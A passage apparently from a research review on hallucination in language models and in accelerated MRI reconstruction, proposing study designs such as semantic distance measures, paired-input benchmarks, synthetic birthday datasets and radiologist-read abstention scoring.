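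In reasoning, deleting one step can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) keeps only claims that are true and that follow from the other claims it keeps. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this method assumes someone knows the true logical links between the claims, which may not be the case in practice.

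### Missing methods for text

Some of the methods below may exist in work not discussed here, but none of the studies described so far supplies them.

Researchers still need a validated measure of the distance between meanings. Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, which is why "1998" and "1 October 1998" caused a false alarm. The share of questions that two texts answer differently is a more gradual measure, but the result depends on which questions are asked. Researchers could take answers from one field, such as drug doses, and make controlled changes like dropping a "not", altering a number or rewording a sentence. Pharmacists would then rate how much it would matter if a patient followed one version instead of the other. The best measure would be the one that most accurately predicted these ratings on new answers and in a second field. Researchers would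 also have to check how often the measure violates the triangle inequality, since the imaging bounds depend on that inequality.

Tests also need pairs of nearly identical inputs with different true answers. A benchmark could ask the same question about two copies of a contract that differ only in the notice period, 30 days in one and 60 in the other. As with the paired questions about images, a model that always gives the same answer would get no pair right. Other pairs could black out the notice period, so that the two contracts look identical and the correct response is to say that it is missing. The benchmark would then separate errors that careful reading could avoid from guesses about missing information.

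Unavoidable error is harder to estimate for individual questions, because nobody can list every world that might have produced a model's training data. Researchers could get around this by inventing people and giving each a random birthday, then training a model on text that states the full date for some people, only the month for others and nothing for the rest. If the model has to name a date, the smallest possible error rates for these three groups are 0%, about 97% and 99.7%. Errors in the first group must come from the model or its training. The study could then check whether semantic entropy and other detectors rank the questions in the same order as the known limits. Repeating it with models of different sizes would show how much of the remaining error comes from a lack of memory.

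Given the theorems on realistic output, researchers need a test of whether a text could be true at all. For a biography, this includes checking that the statements are consistent, for example that no degree is dated before the person's birth. Researchers could collect true biographies, create impossible ones by merging two lives or moving a date, and test whether a checker can tell them apart. The true set should include many unusual lives, because a checker that only recognizes what is typical would reject them. The study should report how many impossible texts the checker catches and how many unusual but true ones it rejects.

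### Missing methods for imaging

Imaging research has better bounds than language research but counts errors more crudely. Hakim and colleagues counted the sequences that contained new artifacts, whereas a language benchmark would count individual false claims. In a comparable imaging study, researchers would scan each patient fully, then discard part of the data and reconstruct images from the rest to simulate an accelerated scan. One group of radiologists would list every finding in the full scans, and another would do the same for the reconstructions without seeing the originals. Matching the lists would give the number of invented findings per 100 scans and the share of real findings that were lost. Radiologists also disagree about ordinary scans, so a third group should read the full scans again to show how many of the differences are unrelated to the reconstruction.

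Such a study would have to be large, because finding no invented lesions in 300 scans would still be consistent with a true rate of 1%. If only one patient in 50 has the relevant kind of lesion, measuring how often the method erases it would take thousands of patients.

Imaging scores should also credit abstention. Squared error rewards a blurred average, but realism scores penalize blur, and a doctor may not realize that it means "unknown". A reconstruction method could instead mark regions where the measurement doesn't determine an important detail. The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues could then be applied to each detail, and a marked region would count as an abstention. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, the penalty for a false lesion would be nine times the credit for a correct detail.

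Researchers could test this with pairs of images, like the brain scans with and without a pineal cyst, where the right response is to mark the spot. A method that marked the entire scan would score zero, the same as one that returned no image. The study should also give the marked images to radiologists and record whether they order another scan when they should, because marks that radiologists ignore, or that appear on every patient's scan, wouldn't prevent any errors.
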